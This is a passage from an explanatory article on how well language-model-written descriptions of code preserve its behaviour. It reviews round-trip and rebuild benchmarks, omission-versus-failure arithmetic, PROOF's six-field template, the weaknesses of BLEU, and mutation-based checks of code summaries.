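- The second description includes the condition, and the rebuilt code passes the tests. It removes the oldest item where the original only looks at it, but this makes no difference, since the deque was about to drop that item anyway.
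- The third description points to the newest item instead of the oldest. This is a misdescription.

The example therefore scores 1/3. One failed rebuild followed an omission and the other a false statement, so the failures don't all have the same cause. Allamanis and colleagues call the example cherry-picked but representative, and report that descriptions "often" fail to capture an important part of the logic. Like Min and colleagues, they don't count how often.

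The model left out the condition in the first description but mentioned it in the second, with the same prompt and the same limit, so the code's difficulty didn't force the omission. Under a tight limit, what a description covers can matter as much as its length. The first description lists individual operations, such as which variable takes which value, while the second gives the function's purpose and has room left for the condition.

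### Is this anything more than accuracy?

The two papers disagree about whether a round trip measures a separate ability. Min and colleagues argue that self-consistency is distinct from ordinary accuracy, because some pairs of models rank in the opposite order on the two measures. For example, StarChat-Beta solved more HumanEvalPlus problems than Code Llama-Instruct 7B (25.2% against 16.0%) but had a lower SC₅ (11.0% against 14.1%). The same reversal occurred on MBPP.

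Allamanis and colleagues reply that round-trip correctness closely tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96 with pass@1 across the seven models in the table above. They found the same correlation on ARCADE, a benchmark of data science tasks in notebooks. Model size alone doesn't explain this, since the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and their round-trip correctness still tracks their pass@1.

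These findings are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about what "distinct" should mean. When pass@1 ranges from 19.5% to 75.6%, a high correlation mainly shows that strong models beat weak ones at both tasks. The same holds in Min and colleagues' own results, where the correlation between pass@1 and SC₅ works out at about 0.92 across thirteen models on HumanEvalPlus. Even with a correlation that high, models close together on one measure can rank in a different order on the other. Allamanis and colleagues' results also include two similar models that differ on a second measure. Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same round-trip correctness, but Nano 2's descriptions contributed 3.7 points of it and PaLM's contributed 9.8.

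Some of the correlation is also built in, because half of every round trip is writing code from a description, which is what pass@1 measures. Round-trip correctness is further tied to accuracy because the rebuilt code must behave like a correct reference solution, whereas a model can be self-consistent while repeating its own mistakes.

For a study of omissions, lift is probably the most useful of these numbers because it subtracts what the model could have guessed from the context. But it also depends on how well the model writes code, so even a perfect description has no lift if the model can't implement it.

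### Why the failure rate isn't the omission rate

It's tempting to take the share of failed round trips as an estimate of how often descriptions omit something. A little arithmetic shows why this doesn't work. Let o be the probability that a description omits a detail that the tests check. Let d be the chance that the model fills the gap correctly by default, and let g be the failure rate when the description is complete. The overall failure rate is then

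$$f = o(1-d) + (1-o)\,g$$

The first term covers omissions that the model didn't repair. The second covers everything else, such as coding errors and descriptions that mention every behaviour but get one wrong. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a program with the gap filled correctly has no other fault. Two different situations can give the same result. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

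| Omission rate o | Default is right d | Other failures g | Failures from omissions | Failures from other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

In the first row, three in ten descriptions omit something, and these omissions cause about two thirds of the failures. In the second row, only one in ten descriptions omits something, and most failures have other causes. An experimenter who saw only the 22% failure rate couldn't tell which row applied.

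Solving for the omission rate shows what else the experimenter would need:

$$o = \frac{f-g}{1-d-g}$$

GPT-4 failed 16% of its first rounds on HumanEvalPlus. If omissions caused all of these failures and its defaults for missing details were never right, the omission rate was also 16%. If the defaults were right half the time, the rate was 32%. If GPT-4 would have failed just as often with complete descriptions, the rate could have been zero. The omission rate can therefore be higher or lower than the failure rate.

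Researchers could measure g by giving the model complete, human-checked descriptions and counting the failures. They could measure d by deleting one detail from each of those descriptions and counting how often the model restores it. Neither of the 2024 papers did this. Allamanis and colleagues came closest when they gave models an uninformative comment, which in effect omits every detail at once. The models rebuilt between 7% and 15% of the HumanEval functions from it, with the function's name still visible. The chance of restoring a single missing detail should be much higher, and it would vary a lot with the detail.

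*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on generating code in the chip-design language Verilog, includes a theorem that seems to contradict this. The theorem states that under idealised conditions, a successful round trip guarantees that both the description and the rebuilt code are correct. The conditions include that the model always produces the same description for a given program and the same program for a given description. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, which here means that the rebuilt code can't contain more information about the original than the description did.

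That reasoning works for a whole collection of programs but not for a single program. If every program in the collection comes back intact, no two different programs can have had the same description. But suppose a model always describes all four programs from the earlier example as "returns the smallest even number", and always turns that sentence back into the version that has no filter and raises an error. The round trip succeeds for that program and fails for the other three, even though the description omits as much about that program as about the others.

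### Newer models

RoundTripCodeEval, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026), gives a model some text and the code of a compression algorithm, and the model has to work out the compressed output by itself, or the reverse. Run-length encoding, the simplest of the four algorithms, encodes "aaab" as three a's and one b. Despite its name, the benchmark is not a successor to these experiments, because it contains no descriptions. It also requires an exact match, whereas a round trip through a description only requires code that behaves the same as the original.

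Maveli and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 33 billion parameters. None produced a correct output for Huffman encoding, which gives frequent characters shorter codes. The strongest, QwQ-32B, still scored zero after fine-tuning on step-by-step records of the algorithm running. This matters for descriptions only indirectly. A model that can't trace what a program does may well describe it wrongly, which would raise g, but the benchmark doesn't measure o.

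*EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to IdentityChain. It had 96 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, alternate between writing code and summarising it for up to ten loops on MBPP+. By the end, the share of problems with working code had fallen by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points, depending on the model. Loss over repeated round trips therefore persisted in 2025 models, though it was small for the best of them.

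Their ranking uses a score called Average Sustainable Loops, which weights each problem by the square of the number of loops it survived, divides by ten, and includes another model's rating of how similar the successive prompts were. A problem that survives all ten loops contributes 10, but one that survives five contributes at most 2.5, so the score is not simply the average number of loops survived. Claude Opus 4 had the highest score, 7.786, followed by Qwen3-235B with 7.689. Qwen3 ranked above o3-mini and o4-mini even though both had solved more problems at the start, so the order changes for this generation of models too.

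In the paper's main example, the original problem requires a function that checks whether a list is a full run of consecutive integers without duplicates, and o3-mini's first program does this correctly. By the fifth loop, the prompt derived from the model's own summaries omits the condition on duplicates and reads "contains an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers from its minimum to its maximum value". The new program converts the list to a set, which discards duplicates, and compares the set with the full range. For [1, 2, 2, 3], the first program returns False and the new one returns True.

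It makes more sense to attribute the error to the later prompt than to the code, because the prompt doesn't rule out duplicates and the program is a reasonable implementation of it. Fang and colleagues instead blame the code and call the later prompt semantically equivalent to the original. The failure follows the same pattern as the worked example, this time in a reasoning model released in 2025.

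The prompts keep the function's name and one test, which makes lost details easier to recover, although the test in this example, that [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give True, couldn't have revealed the missing check. But the model also has to write its summaries in the same short format as the original problems. As with the other studies, some of the loss may come from the format.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, removed most of that pressure. Their basic prompt tells the model to summarise a Python function in natural language and output only the summary. It sets no length limit and includes no example. Eleven models summarised 500 functions: all of HumanEval, and 112 each from MBPP, BigCodeBench and The Vault, a large collection of code with documentation. A separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash then rebuilt each function from its summary, name, parameters and parameter types.

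The researchers compared the programs by differential fuzzing, which automatically generates many inputs and runs both programs on each. The correctness score is the share of inputs on which the outputs agree. It was 0.88 for summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.87 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.82 for Phi-3.5 Mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters. Two checks suggest that the score is meaningful. It matched human preferences on 96% of 84 pairs of summaries, though the judges were two of the researchers and pairs on which they disagreed were excluded. Replacing Gemini with either of two other models as the rebuilder changed scores by only about 0.05 on average, so the result doesn't depend much on the summarizing and rebuilding models having the same default assumptions.

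A score of 0.88 is an average over inputs, not the share of functions rebuilt correctly, and it isn't comparable with SC₁. A missing boundary case can barely affect it. If only 2% of the generated lists contain no positive even number, a rebuilt function that mishandles only those lists still scores 0.98. If most of the generated inputs are unusual, the same omission could lower the score far more.

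Dristi and Dwyer also had a model compress each summary, and recorded how much text it could remove without changing how the rebuilt code behaved. On average, it could remove 58% of the text in Gemini's summaries. These summaries were the wordiest and most redundant in the study, and often went through the implementation step by step. They still lost some behaviour, which is hard to explain by a general preference for short text.

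Dristi and Dwyer mention that an overly concise summary may omit behaviour, but they don't measure how often that happens. Their closest test was a second prompt that asked for summaries that were correct, free of low-level detail, concise and fluent. Conciseness rose by up to six percentage points, and correctness stayed about the same. This is mild evidence that asking for concision does little harm when the same prompt also asks for accuracy, at least when most of the words removed were redundant.

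## Round-trip experiments on whole files and repositories

Source files in working software can have thousands of lines, and their functions depend on imports, constants and helper functions that a description may leave out. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog ran round trips on such files, extending the method that IdentityChain and round-trip correctness apply to shorter code.

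The benchmark has three stages. In the describe stage, a model reads one source file, without its tests, and writes a description. In the regenerate stage, a separate call to the model writes the file again from the description. This call also gets the surrounding package and a list of the public names the new file must define, because other files use those names. In the evaluate stage, the original tests run on the new file to measure its fidelity.

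Both writing stages used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, with the randomness switched off. The output still varied a little, so Arman and Molybog ran each file three times. They set no length limit in the prompt for descriptions and asked for the inputs, outputs and edge cases of every function, "detailed enough that another engineer could reimplement it".

A description that simply copied the code would have perfect fidelity, so the benchmark also measures how compact each description is:

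$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{tokens in the description}}{\text{tokens in the code}}$$

A density of 0.25 means that the description is a quarter as long as the code.

The files come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests that check it. Arman and Molybog kept problems whose fix changes a single source file, then narrowed these down to SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. They also dropped problems whose original code didn't pass its own tests on a current version of Python. Eleven remained. (The paper gives the starting pool as 2,294 Verified problems, but that is the size of the full SWE-bench.)

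| File | Lines | Density | Fidelity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 ± 0.09 |
| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 ± 0.19 |
| unitsystem_v2 | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 ± 0.54 |
| homomorphisms | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 ± 0.00 |
| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 ± 0.32 |
| lambdify | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 ± 0.19 |
| symbol | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
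| pycode | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| gamma_matrices | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Mean fidelity was 0.32. Only the shortest file was reproduced intact on every run, and its description was more than 1.5 times as long as its code. Four files failed every test on every run. The two "unitsystem" entries look like versions of the same module, so the eleven entries probably represent ten distinct files.

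### What the descriptions lost

Descriptions repeatedly omitted exact strings that the tests expect, such as the wording of an error message. Other recurring omissions were imports, which load code from other files, and constraints that the original code enforced, such as a rule that an object can't change once it exists. Arman and Molybog give no counts for these omissions, so their results don't show which was most common.

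Most of the files that scored zero failed for a different reason. Python couldn't load the rebuilt file because it had a syntax error, a wrong internal signature or an import of a name that doesn't exist. The rest of SymPy loads these modules before any test starts, so one such defect fails every test. Omissions in the description may have caused some of these defects, but others were probably ordinary coding errors that a better description wouldn't have prevented.

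The spread between runs also suggests that failures tended to be all-or-nothing. For unitsystem_v2, a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.54 over three runs are possible only if one run scored about zero and the other two around 0.9. The figures for ast and lambdify fit two runs at zero and a third at about 0.55 for ast and 0.33 for lambdify.

This makes fidelity fall with file length even if the model's error rate per detail stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a rebuilt file loads only if every detail needed for loading is right, and that the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. A small file with 5 such details would load about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), while a large file with 100 would load only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

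### Completeness, length and density

To rule out coding skill as a factor, Arman and Molybog designed a task that needed almost no code. The model had to return five configuration values, such as a maximum number of retries, that appeared only in the description. Descriptions containing one, three and five of the values produced exactly one, three and five correct answers. A 38-word description with all five values worked as well as a 664-word one, even for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

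In the earlier formula, this task brings d (the chance that a default fills the gap correctly) and g (failures from other causes) close to zero, so the failure rate roughly equals the omission rate. The test therefore isolates the effect of omissions, but its first result is rather predictable, since no model can guess an arbitrary number it hasn't seen.

A harder version had 28 settings with easily confused names, such as `max_retries` and `max_retry_delay`, and checked ten of them. The short description scored perfectly, while the long one scored zero because it explained each setting in ordinary words without giving its exact name. Arman and Molybog ruled out length as the cause by writing another long description with the exact names buried in filler text. Every model they tried did as well with it as with the short one.

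They conclude that fidelity depends mainly on how complete the description is, and that length is secondary. Yet across the eleven SymPy files, density and fidelity have a correlation of 0.88. Both findings can be true if files with denser descriptions were rebuilt more faithfully because those descriptions contained more of the details. The configuration test changed the number of words but kept the facts fixed, whereas a longer description of a real file usually contains more facts.

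The eleven files can't confirm this explanation, because the study didn't count how many of each file's details its description included. Density also tends to fall as files get longer, with a correlation of −0.77 in the table above. Multiplying density by the number of lines gives a rough estimate of description length. By that estimate, `rings` is about 50 times as long as `contains`, but its description is only about seven times as long. So the large files had both thinner descriptions and more places where a single error could stop them from loading.

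File length doesn't explain everything either, since its correlation with fidelity is only −0.54. The files `point` and `lambdify` are about equally long, but `point` had twice the density and scored 0.67, compared with 0.11 for `lambdify`. This suggests that density, or something correlated with it, affects fidelity, but the two files may also differ in how much of SymPy depends on them. A better experiment would describe the same file several times with different amounts of detail.

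### Optimising the prompt for descriptions

Arman and Molybog came closer to that experiment when they used the benchmark to improve the prompt itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the current prompt, along with the fidelity and word count of the descriptions it had produced, and rewrote it. The loop kept the new prompt if it improved this score:

$$J = \text{mean fidelity} - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{mean number of words}}{300}$$

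An extra 300 words are therefore worth including only if they raise fidelity by more than 0.1. This is a penalty per word, like the one in the speaker model, but here the researchers set it themselves.

On three training files, fidelity first rose to 1.0, and then the descriptions became shorter while fidelity stayed at 1.0. On two files that the loop hadn't used, the new prompt raised mean fidelity from 0.5 to 1.0 with fewer words than the original. This gain could come from one file going from complete failure to complete success. Three repeat runs of the optimiser also reached full fidelity on the training files, which makes a lucky search less likely but doesn't enlarge the sample.

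The new prompt calls for every import, every constant with its exact name and value, exact function signatures and default values, and the conditions for each return value and exception. These items match the losses that Arman and Molybog had found by hand, although the optimiser had received only scores. The last item would have covered the −1 in the worked example. The prompt also excludes design rationale and standard language features from the description, so it changes the description's content as well as its length.

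Prompt optimisation doesn't always help. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (Grynets, Piznak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company EPAM that turns code into text and back. The researchers tried an automatic optimiser, but it found nothing better than their original prompt. That prompt already fixed the structure of the description and required the model to preserve the names in the code, which probably left less room for improvement.

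### Fixing bugs with and without the source code

The optimised descriptions also helped Gemini Flash fix bugs without seeing the source file. The model had to write the complete corrected file from the bug report, either alone or with a description of the file as it was before the fix. On average, it passed 8% of the tests with the bug report alone, 21% with a description from the original prompt, and 71% with one from the optimised prompt. The optimised descriptions did best on nine of the eleven files (the paper gives ten, but its results show nine).

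The results are most interesting for the four files that had failed every round trip:

| File | Bug report alone | With original description | With optimised description |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbol | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| gamma_matrices | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| pycode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| rings | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Three of them now passed nearly all their tests, so the model was able to write these files, and the original descriptions were a large part of the problem. This is better evidence than the correlation because it compares two descriptions of the same file. It doesn't fully separate completeness from length, since Arman and Molybog don't report how long the optimised descriptions of these files were. Some of the eleven files may also have been among those used to optimise the prompt.

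When the agent could read the source file, which is how coding agents normally work, the benefit disappeared. In the largest comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 problems from the bug report alone and 29 when it also had a description of about 80 words. In a smaller comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 of 15 problems from the bug report alone, 8 with a short description added and 4 with a full-length one. Agents with a full-length description sometimes rewrote a whole file that needed only a small edit.

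These results make a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. To check that the set-up could detect an improvement, Arman and Molybog also gave the agent notes from related past tasks, which the benchmark's creators had found helpful. The agent then solved 15 of 29 problems instead of 14. This is weak confirmation, because the short description also gained one problem in a similar comparison (16 of 32 instead of 15), and Arman and Molybog treat that gain as no better than zero.

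The null result is still unsurprising, because an agent that can read the −1 in the code doesn't need a description to mention it. An omission matters when the description replaces the code, or when the description was the only place to record something the code doesn't show.

Arman and Molybog tested the second case with three small hand-written programs. In one, access rules should apply in order of priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority, but the existing code just uses the first rule that matches. A weak model failed all three attempts to add a function with the intended behaviour when it had only the code, and succeeded in all three with a hand-written description. Because the original program doesn't follow the intended rule, no model could have recovered it by describing the code, and a round trip couldn't reveal that the description left it out.

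### PROOF and its six-field template

A prompt can request certain details, but the model may still skip them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, use a stricter format in a system called PROOF (Provable Representation of Original Functionality). For every function, the model has to fill in six fields:

- what the function is for
- its inputs and outputs, including constraints on the values it returns
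- its programming language, whether it has side effects, and whether it is safe to run in parallel
- the other functions it calls
- the data it reads or changes
- the errors it raises or catches

Classes have extra fields for their stored data and for conditions that must always hold. In the worked example, the −1 clearly belongs under outputs. No field is an obvious fit for the filter "positive", but PROOF also splits each function into segments such as loops and branches before filling in the fields, which should make a skipped condition less likely. A separate program then reads the fields for function calls and links the descriptions into a map of the whole project.

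To check the descriptions, PROOF rebuilds the entire project from them and runs the original tests. Its fidelity counts only tests that the original code C passes, so the rebuilt code Ĉ doesn't have to fix old bugs:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|\text{Pass}(C) \cap \text{Pass}(\hat{C})|}{|\text{Pass}(C)|}$$

If some tests fail, the model uses the failures to repair the code and update the descriptions, for up to two rounds. The paper reports the share of tests passed after zero, one and two rounds as Pass@1, Pass@2 and Pass@3, which are different from the pass@k defined earlier.

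Zhang and colleagues compared PROOF with three other systems on Flask (about 9,500 lines), Seaborn (29,000) and Pytest (38,000), using Claude 5 Sonnet. RepoAgent writes free-text documentation, RPG-Encoder produces a graph with short statements of what each part is for, and the third is EPAM's system. These are the percentages of tests passed:

| Project | Stage | PROOF | EPAM | RepoAgent | RPG-Encoder |
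|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | first attempt | 84.9 | 31.8 | 4.3 | 57.8 |
| Flask | after two repairs | 100 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 99.2 |
| Seaborn | first attempt | 83.5 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 3.5 |
| Seaborn | after two repairs | 100 | 59.6 | 51.3 | 38.9 |
| Pytest | first attempt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pytest | after two repairs | 96.8 | 8.1 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

The first attempt is a better guide to what the descriptions originally contained, because later attempts also use details from failed tests. A final score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the first description was complete.

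Even the pass rate on the first attempt can exaggerate how much detail a description lost. PROOF's rebuilt version of Pytest passed no tests, but its code structure was 96% similar to the original's, and one round of repairs raised the pass rate to 91%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in how the parts fit together, which spread through the tightly connected project. As with the SymPy files, a score of zero shows that something essential broke, but the description may still have kept most of its details.

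The Seaborn comparison is good evidence that more words don't guarantee more of the right details. RepoAgent wrote about 550,000 words, over four times as many as PROOF's 127,000, but its rebuilt code passed only 30.0% of the tests at first, compared with PROOF's 83.5%. EPAM's system wrote 238,000 words and passed none. PROOF's descriptions still had more than four words per line of code, so they weren't short.

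It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the six fields. PROOF also differs from its rivals in how it divides the code and links the parts, and the study didn't test a version of PROOF with free text instead of the fields. EPAM's system isn't purely free text, since Grynets and colleagues list eleven things its descriptions should typically cover, including conditions, side effects and error handling. The model also matters. With the same template, PROOF's first attempt at Seaborn passed 72.1% of the tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.7% with GPT-5.5. Each model both wrote and read the descriptions, so these figures don't show how much of the gap came from writing them and how much from reading them.

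Three people also rated the text directly, scoring descriptions of 21 functions from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. PROOF led by only about 0.3 points on whether the descriptions were true to the code, but scored 4.4 on completeness against 3.3 for RepoAgent and 1.9 for EPAM. This suggests that the other systems' descriptions more often left things out than got them wrong. However, the completeness gap probably overstates PROOF's advantage, because the raters' definition of completeness (inputs and outputs, side effects, errors and dependencies) closely matches the fields in PROOF's template.

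Arman and Molybog found a similar weakness in OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents. They ran its documentation for three files through their own regenerate stage, and it scored lower on fidelity than their descriptions for all three files and zero for two. The documentation for those two files described the public functions clearly but omitted an internal helper function or a class attribute that other code needed. Someone learning to use the module might not have noticed either omission.

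### When the specification comes first

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) starts from a specification rather than a description of existing code. Ding and Stevens used language models to rewrite popular Python libraries as single files that depend only on Python's standard library. For each of 44 modules, a developer wrote a contract covering the required behaviour, errors and deliberate exclusions. One model session wrote code from the contract, and another wrote tests from the contract without seeing the code. Ding and Stevens later ran human-written tests that the models hadn't seen.

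| Module | Held-out tests passed | Where the specification left room |
|---|---|---|
| yaml | 67 of 67 | very little |
| dotenv | 53 of 56 | a few edge cases |
| markdown | 80 of 110 | ambiguous or extended syntax |
| retry | 7 of 36 | parameter names and ways of calling the code |
| filelock | 0 of 13 | parameter names and ways of calling the code |

Tighter specifications went with more tests passed. Most of the failures in retry and filelock came from code that satisfied its own contract, but the contract left open choices that the outside tests depended on. The same problem affected 33 of 40 modules at the first step, where the human-written tests load names that the specification did not fix.

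Ding and Stevens conclude that specification completeness predicts success and matters more than the choice of model. They may be right, but they didn't score the completeness of each specification before running the tests, and they give no figures for the comparison with stronger models. YAML is also a widely used standard format, so a model probably knows how a YAML library should behave even if the contract leaves details out.

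Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *SWE-Proof*. They wrote formal specifications, which a computer can check code against, for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%, but having it write its own specification first brought no improvement. When its specifications were faulty, they usually constrained only part of the required behaviour, which is the same kind of error as leaving details out of an English description.

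Extra documentation helps less when it has the wrong kind of detail. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries, either from a statement of each library's purpose alone or from that statement plus requirements and architecture documents. The added documents made the task description almost five times as long, but the share of hidden tests passed rose only from 33.7% to 35.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the documents, the agent did divide the code into modules more like the original's.

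The model that wrote these documents had seen a map of each project's dependencies and files such as the README, but not the code inside the functions. It therefore had little chance to record a filter or a default return value. The agent also reached its limit of 1,000 steps in 69% of runs, so better documents might have helped more if the limit had been higher.

### Finding omissions in practice

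Rebuilding code from a description can reveal omissions that are easy to miss when reading the description. The score is harder to interpret for whole files than for single functions, because a lost −1 may fail one test in a hundred while a missing import fails them all. It helps to separately provide the names that other files need, as Arman and Molybog did, and to fix loading errors before interpreting the score. Each remaining failure then has to be checked individually to see whether the description left out a fact needed for the repair or the model made a coding error despite having that fact.

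The tests also have to come from a source other than the description. Nothing in the description "returns the smallest even number" would lead a model to write a test for the −1. In the library study, all 44 modules passed their own correctness suites, yet most of those with human-written tests failed at the first step.

Even independent tests miss many errors. In *SWE-Proof*, about a quarter of the AI-written fixes that passed every SWE-bench test were still wrong on some input. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a search for weak tests in the same benchmark. Stronger tests for 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified showed that 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed the original tests (15.7%) were wrong. SymPy, the source of all eleven files in the round-trip benchmark, was one of the two projects with the most weak tests, so some of the descriptions in that benchmark may have lost more detail than their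 fidelity suggests.

Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected correct solutions. One test loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem. In a round trip, code written from a description that includes all the behaviour users care about could still fail a test like this.

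These samples are too small and narrow to give a dependable omission rate for software in general. If the eleven SymPy files were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for mean fidelity would be roughly 0.09 to 0.56. The files come from one project with an unusual subject, and the PROOF results cover three more projects, all in Python.

The code may also have been in the models' training data. Arman and Molybog chose SWE-bench Verified partly because developers are supposed to exclude it from training, but that protection seems weak. OpenAI found that every model it tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce fixes or exact problem text for some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of leakage in more than 65% of the problems for every model it tested.

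A model that has memorized SymPy could restore a detail that the description left out, and the round trip wouldn't reveal the omission. Gemini Flash averaged 0.08 from bug reports alone, which suggests that it couldn't reproduce these files from memory. But recalling one default value is much easier than recalling a whole file, so tests on private or newly written code would be more convincing.

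## Checking descriptions directly against the code

A failed round trip doesn't show whether the description left something out or the model made a mistake in the new code. Researchers can avoid that question by judging the description itself. They can read it beside the code, or change the code and see whether the model describes it differently. The model can also write the description as conditions that a computer can test.

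### Why counting shared words doesn't work

The cheapest way to judge a description is to count the words it shares with one that a person wrote. The most popular score of this kind is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the description that also appear in the human reference, c is the number of words in the description, and r is the number in the reference. The first factor lowers the score of a description shorter than the reference.

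Suppose the reference for the worked example is "returns the smallest positive even number, or −1 if there is none". Three descriptions then get these scores:

| Description | Problem | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| returns the smallest positive even number, or 0 if there is none | false | 0.73 |
| returns the smallest positive even number | omits the −1 | 0.37 |
| gives the least even integer above zero; if no such integer exists, gives −1 | none | 0 |

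The false description scores best and the only complete one scores worst. The omission in the second description lowers its score only because it makes the text six words shorter, so leaving out six unimportant words would have lowered the score by the same amount.

BLEU can even score a description higher for leaving out details. Code summarisation almost always uses only one reference, according to *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), and programmers leave things out too. If the reference were "returns the smallest even number", those same five words would score 1, while the full twelve-word description would score 0 because no four consecutive words match.

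Long descriptions have a similar problem. In *Context Matters* (2026), a study of model-written docstrings, the generated summaries were about six times as long as their references, so even an accurate summary could match on at most about a sixth of its words. The study still uses BLEU, but adds a score for similarity of meaning and a language model as judge.

Measuring similarity of meaning may not be enough either. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) examined 141 GPT-3 comments that they could clearly label as accurate or inaccurate. They found no statistically significant relationship between accuracy and scores on either BLEU or SentenceBERT, which compares meanings instead of words. Seven other automatic measures did no better. With 141 comments, they could have missed a weak relationship, but it would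 be of little use for checking individual descriptions.

### Human readers

For their reranking method, CodeRSA, Cao and colleagues needed a model-written description of every candidate program. They checked 400 of these by hand, drawing 80 at random from each of five sets of candidates. The sample covered all the models and benchmarks in their study. Cao and colleagues compared each description with its program and gave it one of three labels:

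| Label | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accurately describes the behaviour | 281 | 70.3% |
| Partially correct | gets the main behaviour right but omits or blurs an important detail | 96 | 24.0% |
| Incorrect | substantially misdescribes the behaviour | 23 | 5.8% |

Flawed descriptions were therefore about four times as likely to be incomplete or vague as to be plainly wrong. The middle label covers both omitted and blurred details, so the share of descriptions that omitted a detail could be well below 24%. A second rating measured how well each description distinguished its program from similar ones. On this scale, 84.8% were rated specific, 10.8% somewhat generic and 4.5% too generic.

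The prompt required descriptions of exactly one sentence for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and two to four sentences for BigCodeBench. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 came from each benchmark, so the effect of the one-sentence limit is unclear. The 24% rate applies only to descriptions written under these length limits.

Other features of the prompt should have reduced omissions. It included instructions to mention ordering and special return values when relevant, and one of its examples ended "or -1 if x is not present", which was a strong hint to include the −1 when describing a similar function. But many of the candidate programs were wrong, and a wrong program often does something odd that is easy to overlook.

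Cao and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed a second short sentence for an important constraint. CodeRSA's accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points in the four settings they tested. CodeRSA only needs enough detail to tell one candidate from another, so the extra sentence may still have made the descriptions more complete.

Kang and colleagues showed three models 180 methods from Java projects and asked for documentation of each, with no length limit. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained something false, compared with at least a third of GPT-3's and half of StarCoder's. All three models are now old. The study also counted only false statements, not omissions, so "returns the smallest positive even number" would pass as accurate despite leaving out the −1.

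In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, an omission turns into a false statement. A function in a file-compression library sets the compression method, and the programmer's comment lists the four methods the library currently supports. The model's comment instead allowed any method in a longer list. The restriction to four doesn't appear in the function's code or in the class around it, so even a careful reader of that code would have missed it.

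Readers with a practical goal may use a looser standard. In *Precision in Practice* (2026), four senior documentation experts reviewed 580 generated summaries for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, and rejected 13.97% of them. Their complaints included missing critical information and incompletely described constraints on a function's use. A summary could pass if it was about as good as the experts' own writing, even if it wasn't detailed enough to rebuild the function.

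### Changing the code to see if the description changes

Software testers have long made small deliberate changes to a program, called mutations, to check whether a set of tests detects them. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to descriptions in *Examining LLMs Ability to Summarize Code Through Mutation-Analysis*. A model explains the original program and, in a fresh session, the mutated one. A person then reads both explanations and tries to identify the change.

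In the worked example, the mutation could replace the −1 with 0. If the model describes both versions as "returns the smallest even number", the reader can't find the change and the test counts as a failure.

Khatib and colleagues used three kinds of mutation. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or parameter, and a decision mutation changes an operator, such as `>` to `<`. They decided against rebuilding the code from the explanation, as in a round trip, because they thought errors in the rebuilding could hide the effect of such small changes.

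The study has 624 evaluations on 62 programs. The first 324 used GPT-4 on 12 programs that GPT-4 itself had largely written, with 27 mutations per program. Two people judged these results and agreed on 96.6% of them. The share of mutations they could identify depended heavily on the kind of program:

| Kind of program | Mutations identified |
|---|---|
| single function | 76.5% |
| single class | 33.3% |
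| several classes | 28.4% |
| several classes running in parallel threads | 17.3% |

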